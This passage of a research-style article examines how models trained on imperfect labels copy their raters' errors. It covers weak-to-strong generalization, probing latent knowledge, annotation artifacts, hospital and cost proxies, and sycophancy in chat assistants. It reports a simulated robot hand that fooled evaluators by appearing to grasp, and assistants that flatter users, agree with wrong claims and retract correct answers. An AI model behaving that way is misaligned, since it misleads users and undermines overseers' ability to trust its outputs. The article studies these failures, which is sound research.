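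They first fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on half of a dataset with correct labels. The supervisor then labelled the other half, and the researchers fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

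Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would recover none of it. *Weak-to-strong generalization* means that the student becomes more accurate than the labels it learned from.

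The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The researchers tried 22 language tasks, chess puzzles and the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The language tasks were yes-or-no questions about subjects such as ethics, common sense and whether a review was positive. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best first move.

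| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
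| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training first to predict the answers themselves: about 10 to 20 points more |

In almost every case the student beat its supervisor, although it was not trained to. But the results were weakest for reward modelling, the task most like learning from human judgements. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models much more capable than people. They left open why reward modelling was so much harder than the language tasks.

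Another limitation of the reward-modelling test is that its "correct" labels were human preferences. A student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict people's choices, including their mistakes, so the test can show whether a model avoids copying a small model's errors but not whether it avoids copying people's.

### How much the students copied

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor and still copy many of its mistakes. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. The student answers 80 correctly and agrees with the supervisor on 80. The student must have copied 15 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes, corrected the other 15 and made five new ones.

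Burns and colleagues found that, on all three types of task, students trained in the ordinary way in many cases agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. Those students must have copied some errors, because otherwise they would have agreed only on questions that the supervisor got right.

Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This is the opposite of what Yudkowsky's argument that better learners find their raters' errors more reliably would lead one to expect. Burns and colleagues thought that pretrained models might have trouble fitting the mistakes of smaller models, at least with the limited data used in fine-tuning. Other researchers had already noticed that networks have surprising difficulty matching one another's predictions, even when they are large enough to do so.

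More training made the copying worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen all the training data once. It hadn't yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors rather than memorising repeated examples. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end on the language tasks, and about five more in reward modelling.

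This resembles the upper edge of Wentworth's window and shows why developers would struggle to locate that edge. The researchers had to check the student against correct labels to find the best moment to stop. When they instead stopped the language-task students based on how well they matched the supervisor's labels, the students recovered ten points less than with ideal stopping.

A change to the training objective helped more. For each example, the student now minimised

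(1 − α) × mismatch with the supervisor's label + α × mismatch with its own best guess

The second term lets a student keep a confident answer when the supervisor disagrees. The researchers raised α gradually during training, up to 0.75 for the largest students. These students copied fewer errors, and in a few cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with their training labels.

The method needed some outside information, though. The researchers had balanced the datasets, so they could set the threshold for a "yes" so that exactly half the examples in each batch passed it. On some tasks the method had little effect or made results worse, including when the student and supervisor were close in size. If the student shares a mistake with its supervisor, the method will make it more confident in that mistake.

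### Errors that are easy to imitate

The same number of label errors can harm a student's accuracy more or less, depending on how easily the student can predict them. Burns and colleagues showed this on science questions with simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The supervisor had access to only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor.

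When the researchers placed the same number of errors at random instead, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor's original labels, which means it averaged away the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

This result weighs against trying to reach Wentworth's window by making the labels noisy enough to hide the judging process. Random errors hide the judging process for a while, but they also hide the goal, and both reappear with enough data. In a separate test with language models, Burns and colleagues added random noise to the supervisor's labels. Students became worse at imitating the supervisor, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

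The team also planted several kinds of error in the language tasks, much as Maxwell had proposed. They started with correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy. They flipped the labels of the longest questions in one version and the shortest in another. In other versions, they flipped the labels of the questions on which a well-trained large model was least confident, or of those it answered correctly with the most confidence.

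All these sets of labels were equally accurate, but they affected the students very differently. With random errors, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training. With a weak model's errors, it often improved and then declined. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students began to copy them much sooner. Errors based on length are very easy to describe, so this fits the earlier calculation, in which models start to copy a simple bias early.

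In the most extreme test, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. This hint always matched the training label, and the students learned to follow it. On average, they recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% without the hint. The hint also reduced recovery with the confidence method from about 80% to 4.6%, although the method still helped on several tasks.

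The large models presumably knew as much about the questions with the hint as without it, but the hint gave them an easier way to predict the labels. This is the study's most informative result for Wentworth's argument, because it shows that a student that can learn the goal may still learn the judge's answers instead if those are easier to learn.

Burns and colleagues warned that their main results may be too optimistic. Nothing in particular would have led their student models to represent the mistakes of a small language model. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, which may make human errors much easier for them to imitate. The researchers suggested checking this by having eight- or nine-year-olds label data for the strongest models.

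"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also raises the concern that the tasks were too familiar. Pretraining text contains many similar questions with good human answers, so the right answers may be easier to draw out than knowledge that no person has written down. A test with images addressed part of this concern. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a network that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%. The same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so training on AlexNet's labels recovered 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and that ceiling. A model can therefore improve on its labels without having seen examples of the task, but AlexNet's errors are no more like a person's than a small language model's are.

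### Which errors a student inherits

Mathematicians have since worked out conditions under which a student should beat its teacher, as these papers call the supervisor. Several of their results take the form of an inequality:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (disagreement − ε)

Disagreement is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's, and ε is a remainder. Charikar and colleagues introduced this kind of bound in 2024 for squared error. Their proof assumed that the possible students form a convex set, meaning that a mixture of any two is also a possible student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption, which neural-network classifiers usually violate.

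Under the inequality, disagreeing with the teacher improves the student only when ε is small, so training can help even though it reduces disagreement. A student that contradicted its teacher at random would have a large ε and gain nothing. Xu and colleagues show that ε vanishes when the student matches the average prediction of all the teachers that could have led to it.

If a teacher is trained many times on different samples of data, each version makes some mistakes of its own and some that all versions share. For example, the teacher's squared error might average 5, of which 3 varies between versions and 2 is common to all of them. A student that predicts the average of the versions keeps only the shared mistakes. Its squared difference from the teacher averages 3, so its own squared error is 5 − 3 = 2.

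This defines "random" more exactly than the digit experiments did. An error can depend on the item and still cancel out, as long as another sample of teachers would have erred differently. Errors caused by a weakness for flattery that all raters share would not cancel out.

Which errors a student inherits also depends on what it can express. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies students that learn linearly, for example by fitting a simple output layer to fixed internal features. Such a student inherits the parts of the teacher's error that its features can express and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with the first set and 6 with the second, because its features can express the larger part of the error only in the second set.

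*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar division in linear regression. The student copies the teacher's errors on the patterns it learns well, but suppresses the noise in the many weak patterns it barely learns. It also fails to learn what the teacher missed, even where it had the features to do so.

A more capable student model doesn't always copy fewer of its teacher's mistakes. It may understand the task better, but it can also represent more of the mistakes. A large language model might have no simple way to represent a small model's odd errors, but it can probably represent most common human errors easily. That would explain why the larger students in the OpenAI experiments copied fewer mistakes, and why the same trend might not hold with human teachers.

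In favourable cases, a student model trained on a teacher's labels can be much more accurate than the teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses networks in which only the last layer learns. For one simple family of targets, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. With other targets, or when training stops at a different point, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

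### Whether the student has to stop early

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how a student can correct its teacher's labels early in training and lose the benefit later. In the paper's model, pictures of a dog may contain an easy clue, such as the face, or a hard one, such as the tail. The teacher can use only the easy clue, so it labels pictures with both clues correctly but guesses on pictures with only a tail. The student can learn about tails from the correctly labelled pictures that contain both.

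With plenty of data, the student reaches almost no true error while it still disagrees with some of its training labels. In experiments, training it further, until it fitted every label, raised its error back close to the teacher's. With little data, there was no such early phase. The student could still fit all the wrong labels and do well on new pictures if it had enough examples, but it did badly if it had too few.

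On pictures with only the hard clue, the teacher in this model is wrong half the time and in no consistent direction, so its errors don't teach the student a false rule about tails. A teacher that consistently labelled dogs as cats when it saw only a tail would be much harder to learn from.

Limiting the number of labels, like stopping training early, can keep a student from copying its teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and a student that are linear models of the same kind and capacity, both trained to completion. The student can outperform the teacher if the number of teacher-labelled examples falls within a certain range. With too few, the student doesn't learn enough about the target, and with too many, it can reproduce the teacher's noise.

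This is the closest the theory comes to Wentworth's window, and Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate exactly where it begins and ends. Depending on how noisy the original labels are and how the data vary, the student can outperform the teacher in one range of sizes or two separate ones, and under some conditions it does so at every size up to the number of input features. When the student has more capacity than the teacher, they find one regime where it must fall within a limited range of sizes and another where it only has to be wide enough and more of the teacher's labels help.

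Early stopping and extra capacity are therefore unnecessary, but something has to keep the student from reproducing the teacher's errors. A shortage of data or a limited set of features can do this. Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that Busbridge and colleagues saw a similar pattern in trained language models in 2025, where adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. However, the errors in Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear models come from random noise in the teacher's training data. Finding a range in which the student has an advantage there doesn't imply that one exists when all human raters share a bias.

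Developers also can't tell from unlabelled data whether a student has improved on its teacher. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, teachers' answers and students' answers, but different correct answers. One teacher's student has an error 3 lower than the teacher's in the first situation and 1 higher in the second. Developers need some correct labels to distinguish the two, although the number depends on how much is unresolved and can be small.

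### Models that answer wrongly on cue

Even when a model's answers copy its labels' mistakes, the right answers may still be available inside it. Burns and colleagues found a hint of this by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on correct labels. The probe was right 72% of the time on the original model, 78% after the model was fine-tuned on a weak supervisor's labels, and 82% when it was fine-tuned on correct labels instead. So training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity.

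Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this by deliberately putting systematic errors in the training labels. They fine-tuned each of eight open models separately on 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. The label was correct if the question mentioned Alice, but followed a rule that was often wrong if it mentioned Bob. For example, Bob accepts the answer to an addition problem only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he looks for words such as "not" and "never".

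The researchers trained probes on questions that mentioned Alice, then tested them on questions that mentioned Bob. They scored each probe by the chance that it rated a true item above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. The best method scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between probes trained on Bob's labels (0.53) and probes trained on Alice's hard questions (0.87).

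The models had therefore learned Bob's rules without losing the correct answers. Probes in the middle layers usually matched the truth whichever name appeared. Probes in later layers, closer to the output, sometimes matched the answer the model was about to give. A developer who chose a late layer could end up with a probe that repeated Bob's mistakes.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned what the probes' readings normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual readings, without needing examples of wrong answers. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, it scored about 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's. On two sets of questions, one about capital cities and one about authors, the models had trouble learning Bob's errors at all. This resembles the large students' difficulty in copying small supervisors.

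Bob's errors are systematic, like the errors that matter in human raters. But the models were also trained on correct labels for the same kinds of question, marked with Alice's name. Those labels trained the models to keep the correct answers, and the name marked when to use them. Human ratings normally include neither a separate set of correct labels nor a name that identifies them. The setup is more like the experiments of Harris and colleagues, who labelled each example with its evaluator, than like ordinary RLHF.

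### What carries over to human raters

The averaging that helped the digit classifiers can't correct a preference for flattery that most raters share. The OpenAI experiments are more encouraging, because their student models did overcome some errors that depended on the item. Whether a reward model would overcome the raters' preference for flattery depends on how easily it can predict that preference. Pretraining probably makes this easy, so the closest comparison is the test with the supervisor's answer in the prompt, or at least the one with errors on the longest questions. Students did badly in the first test and quickly started copying the errors in the second. Stopping training early might still help, but a developer would need correct labels for some pairs with a flattering response to know when to stop.

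The reward model might still represent which answers are false even while it scores them highly. Mallen and colleagues' results make that plausible, and a probe trained on pairs that raters can judge reliably might then work on the flattering ones. In this case, though, nobody would have given the model correct labels for flattering pairs during fine-tuning. Its representation of which answers are false would have to come from pretraining and persist through fine-tuning that rewards ignoring it.

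## Earlier systems in which the recorded signal replaced the goal

The wrong labels in those experiments came from small models or from researchers who planted them. In several systems built before chat assistants, what developers recorded differed unintentionally from what they wanted, because of a camera angle, the habits of people who wrote test questions, hospital equipment or unequal access to doctors. Researchers later found inputs on which the goal and the recorded signal diverge, and these show at least roughly what each system had learned.

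### A hand in front of the camera

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of their behaviour. The agents began by acting at random. Raters read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. They kept comparing new clips as the agents' behaviour changed, so the reward model trained on their choices kept learning too.

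The robot hand that Wentworth cited, which only appeared to grasp the ball, came from this work. It fooled the evaluators because they couldn't judge depth well enough to see that the hand was only in front of the ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate, but they didn't change the learning method. OpenAI gave no figures, so the episode shows that such a failure can happen but not how often.

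The robot had not learned to grasp, and it probably had not learned anything about its evaluators. It started from random movements, and people gave it only their choices between clips. A rule about where to hold the hand relative to the object and the camera would have been enough to win approval. Such a rule relies on a surface cue, although the cue worked only because of how people collected the data.

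The method allowed for some human error by assuming that raters answered at random 10% of the time, so even an obviously worse clip would win 5% of comparisons. This accounts for lapses of attention, but not for a misleading picture that fools every evaluator in the same way.

Christiano and colleagues removed a similar gap in advance. The standard versions of their robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Raters can't see torque, so a robot could hardly have learned the penalty from their comparisons, and the researchers removed it from the goal. In another task, raters' judgements were more useful than the official score because the researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The robot learned faster from these raters than from a simulated rater that always chose the clip with the higher score.

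Training could fail even when every label was correct. In one test, the researchers used a simulated rater that made no mistakes, but collected all its comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had seen only early play and had captured only part of the goal. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevents this. It would not have corrected the hand's behaviour, because evaluators looking through the same camera would have kept approving it.

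### Half of the question

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true, might be true or can't be true if the first is. To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write one sentence of each kind. The goal was to recognise how two sentences relate, but the recorded signal was the kind of sentence the worker had set out to write.

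In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) hid the first sentence of each pair, which should make the task nearly impossible. A simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the second sentence was still right 67.0% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common answer.

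The classifier succeeded because workers had taken shortcuts. They often contradicted a sentence by adding "no" or "nobody". Many SNLI sentences describe pictures of dogs, so "cat" was another sign of a contradiction. Workers wrote sentences that must be true by replacing "dog" with "animal" or removing words. Sentences that might be true tended to be longer, because workers added a reason or a purpose. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors". The words "animal" and "outdoors" were strong signs of a true sentence in SNLI.

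To see whether better models relied on such cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items by whether their classifier had got them right. DIIN, one of the best networks for this task at the time, scored 93.4% on the SNLI items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. On one of MultiNLI's two test sets, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models depended heavily on the cues.

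DIIN had also learned a good deal of the intended goal. The classifier scores zero on the second group by definition, so a model that had learned only the same cues would too. DIIN got nearly three-quarters of the SNLI items in that group right, so it must have used the first sentence, or at least cues that the classifier missed.

Unlike raters' mistakes, these cues don't make any label wrong. A model that understood every pair of sentences perfectly would gain nothing from knowing that "nobody" suggests a contradiction. The cue helps only with pairs that the model finds hard, so it should become less useful as models get better at the task. But when labels contain systematic errors, even a model that has mastered the task gains by predicting those errors.

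Removing the cues is difficult. If developers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a cue for the other two labels. Deleting easy items also removes things a model should learn, such as that dogs are animals. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggested balancing the cues across the labels. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) instead changed the training method, without needing extra data or labels, and applied the new method to the DIIN model. It emphasised testing on other datasets because a model can use the same cues to score well on a test set from the same source.

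### Who wrote the question

Workers can also have individual habits. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base, an early pretrained language model, on each of three datasets: MultiNLI and two smaller collections of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few annotators had written most of the questions in the two smaller collections.

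Adding a code that identified each item's writer raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. Accuracy also rose on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, but that increase could easily have been chance. A writer's identity has nothing to do with whether an answer is correct, so the code helped only because it revealed something about how people had produced the data.

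BERT could often identify the writer without the code. When Geva and colleagues trained it to recognise the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the main writers of MultiNLI.

The researchers then tested BERT on questions by people whose work it had never seen, and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups of new writers, by between 12 and 23 percentage points. The largest drop comes from only about 44 questions, so its exact size is unreliable. On the other two datasets, accuracy dropped in about half the cases.

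To test whether new writers' questions were simply harder, Geva and colleagues held out all the questions by one productive writer, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training set while keeping its size the same. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If the questions had only been hard, a few examples would not have helped so much. On MultiNLI the change was small.

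This is the clearest case so far of a model learning the data-collection process, but it does not prove that BERT represented individual writers while answering questions. The recognition test used a separately trained copy, so it shows only that the text contains enough information to identify a writer. The copy that answered questions may have used that information, or it may have learned many small cues that happened to be common in a few people's writing.

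Some of the loss may occur only when people write the data. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of new contractors almost as well as those of the contractors they were trained on, but both groups were comparing answers written by a model. A person who writes a whole question leaves far more personal traces in the data than one who ranks answers. Geva and colleagues recommended having different people write the training and test items, which would at least expose the problem.

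### Telling hospitals apart

Doctors who use software to find pneumonia on chest X-rays want it to respond to signs of disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained image networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, and kept those from Indiana for testing. Software that read radiologists' reports produced the labels for the two training hospitals.

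Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without. Zech and colleagues used the same ranking measure that Mallen and colleagues used for their probes, on which guessing scores 0.5. Ranking the images by hospital alone scored 0.861.

A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. Knowing which hospital an image came from doesn't help rank patients within the same hospital, so much of the 0.931 must have come from telling the two hospitals apart. The network scored 0.815 on the Indiana images.

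The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), describes one clue, a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have hidden which hospital the image came from. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish images taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, which used scanners from a different manufacturer. The researchers noticed this difference only when they looked through the images themselves.

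To test whether the networks exploited these differences, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how many of the cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Score at the same hospitals | Score at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
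| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, the better the networks scored on new images from those hospitals, but their scores on images from Indiana did not improve. When the rates were equal, the two scores were almost the same. The table is weaker evidence that uneven rates lowered the Indiana scores, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the margins of error on those scores overlap.

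The networks had learned part of the goal, since they ranked patients well above chance within each hospital. They had also learned surface cues to where an image came from. Using the local rate of pneumonia is sensible for patients at those two hospitals, and a doctor would also consider it. But the software at Mount Sinai also counted a case as positive when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so a network that recognised Mount Sinai could also predict the looser labelling rule. In that respect, the cues led the network to copy the data-collection process.

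Balancing the hospitals in the training data makes identifying them less useful for prediction. Developers can also train a network so that its prediction doesn't depend on a particular nuisance feature. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest, and its classifier did better on images from outside hospitals than a standard classifier or earlier methods of correcting the problem. Both methods require developers to know which feature is causing the errors.

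Other cues exist at every hospital. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors have inserted to treat it. A network might learn to look for the drain and miss patients who haven't yet received one, the people who most need a diagnosis. Testing at another hospital might not reveal this, because doctors there insert drains too.

### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems use an algorithm to choose which patients with complex illnesses will get extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital. The goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict what each patient's care would cost.

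The hospital automatically selected patients for extra help if their risk scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

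The cause was unequal access to care, which led the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. This gap was not visible in average spending, which was higher for Black patients ($8,442 a year, compared with $7,540), or in average risk scores, which were also slightly higher. But Black patients also had more active chronic conditions, an average of 1.90 compared with 1.20, so spending per condition was about $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. This comparison is rough because some conditions cost much more to treat than others.

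Checking the algorithm's predictions against recorded costs would not have revealed the problem either, because *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out that it predicted costs equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the gap because they had a separate record of illness, including diagnoses and laboratory results.

The algorithm had learned the data-collection process, in Wentworth's broad sense, because cost depends both on illness and on the other factors that determine whether a sick person gets treatment. It had no raters to model, and nothing suggests that it represented access to care itself. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) describes the failure as a mismatch between target and proxy rather than model bias in the usual sense, and argues that cost would have passed conventional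 validity checks.

Predicting cost more accurately would not have closed the gap. Suppose half the patients with a certain level of illness can easily see a doctor and cost $10,000 a year, while the other half can't and cost $6,000. A model given only their level of illness does best by predicting $8,000 for everyone, which is wrong by $2,000 every time. A model that also uses signs of access can predict both costs exactly, but it gives the second group a lower score even though they are just as ill.

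The researchers changed the label, retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the bias by 84%, according to the trade news site HealthExec. The 2025 study aimed to detect a biased label before training on all the data. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, was enough to choose the least biased of three candidate labels: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The method still requires a recorded outcome that is closer to the goal.

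### What the systems knew beforehand

Wentworth's hope depends on a pretrained concept of the goal, and most of these systems had none. The robot began with random movements. The X-ray networks had trained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, which may have taught them about shapes and textures but not about pneumonia. The classifier that was given half of each item had information only about which words and word pairs appeared in that half. These failures are therefore little evidence of what a model would do if it already had a good concept of grasping or pneumonia.

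The health-cost algorithm is more relevant to his argument. A good concept of illness would have helped it predict costs, but signs of access to care would have helped further, and it was trained on far more than a handful of patients. It plausibly had more data than the upper limit of the window.

Relevant pretraining doesn't by itself stop a model from using a cue that predicts its labels. BERT had learned from large amounts of text before Geva and colleagues fine-tuned it, and it still did badly on OpenBookQA questions by unfamiliar writers. *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks* (Bhullar, 2023) found that ELECTRA-small, another pretrained language model, relied on the writers' habits in SNLI, and proposed adding training examples to correct one of the resulting biases. Clymer and colleagues' much larger reward model kept choosing short answers after training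 in which the better answer was always shorter.

A model may rely less on the habits of the people who wrote its training data when it understands the task better. BERT answered 83% of the MultiNLI items correctly and lost little accuracy on items by new writers, while on OpenBookQA it answered only about half correctly and lost a lot. That would fit this explanation, but MultiNLI also has about 74 times as many items and more than four times as many writers, and Geva and colleagues suggest that this accounts for the difference. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a weak and a strong pretrained model on questions by the same few people, then comparing how much accuracy each loses on questions by others.

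## Chat assistants that learned what raters reward

Chat assistants have the relevant pretraining that most of those systems lacked. If that pretraining makes the intended goal easy to learn, assistants trained on human judgements should benefit.

Assistants are often sycophantic, agreeing with users who are wrong. Raters may have taught them this by preferring answers that agree. But the reward model may also have turned raters' mild preference into a strong one, or the assistant may have agreed too readily before anyone rated its answers, because it learned from ordinary text in which people often agree with each other. More careful raters would help only if raters were the cause.

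### Agreeing with users who are wrong

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants trained with human feedback: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When users asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, the assistants praised it more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised for correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy also fell when users suggested a wrong answer, even hesitantly, by up to 27% for Llama 2.

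Some of this happens even when the assistant can give the right answer. The researchers chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly, then named the wrong poet for each one and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the mistake without correcting it.

In these cases the assistants followed the user instead of the goal. But each had gone through pretraining and several kinds of fine-tuning, so their behaviour alone doesn't show which stage caused this.

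### What raters preferred

To see what raters had rewarded, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's published helpfulness data, in which crowd workers chose the better of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and closeness to the user's views. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice when the others were equal. It correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

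Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

A preference that small can still change a model a lot. Suppose that agreeing answers beat equally good disagreeing ones 56% of the time, which makes agreement worth 0.24 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose also that training uses the penalty described earlier, which keeps a model close to its starting point, with β at 0.1 and natural logarithms instead of base 2. The highest-scoring policy then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.24/0.1), or about 11. A model that began by agreeing with 10% of mistaken users would end up agreeing with about 55%, or 93% if β were 0.05. Real training usually stops before it reaches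 this point, but it can still amplify a weak bias in the ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also had people choose between a correction and a persuasive falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the colour red angers bulls. For each, they prepared an answer that convincingly agreed with the user and another that explained why the user was wrong. Five crowd workers judged each pair without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

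That experiment may understate the problem, because the crowd workers did not hold the false beliefs themselves. A user who does hold them has more reason to dislike a correction.

Agreement is often the right response, though, and a study that counts all of it as sycophancy will exaggerate the raters' mistakes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished sycophancy from warranted agreement by first judging whether each user's claim was valid. They applied an automated grader to comparisons from Anthropic's collection, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena records the votes of people who compare answers on a public website, and Community Alignment used annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

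The table shows how often raters chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

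In many of the comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. This is close to what we would expect from Sharma and colleagues' analysis.

The last row is the most informative because it covers cases where agreeing with the user is a mistake. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred the agreeable answer, Anthropic's crowd workers slightly preferred it, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Raters' taste for flattery therefore depends partly on who they are, which examples they see and what developers ask them to judge, all of which are part of the data-collection process.

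The second row suggests how a model could become sycophantic even if raters made no mistakes. When users are right, raters have good reason to prefer answers that agree with the users. A reward model trained mostly on such cases could learn to reward agreement, even when users are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the three collections to test it. A reward model that did this would have learned a surface cue, much as networks learned that "nobody" signals a contradiction.

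### Labels that record no clear preference

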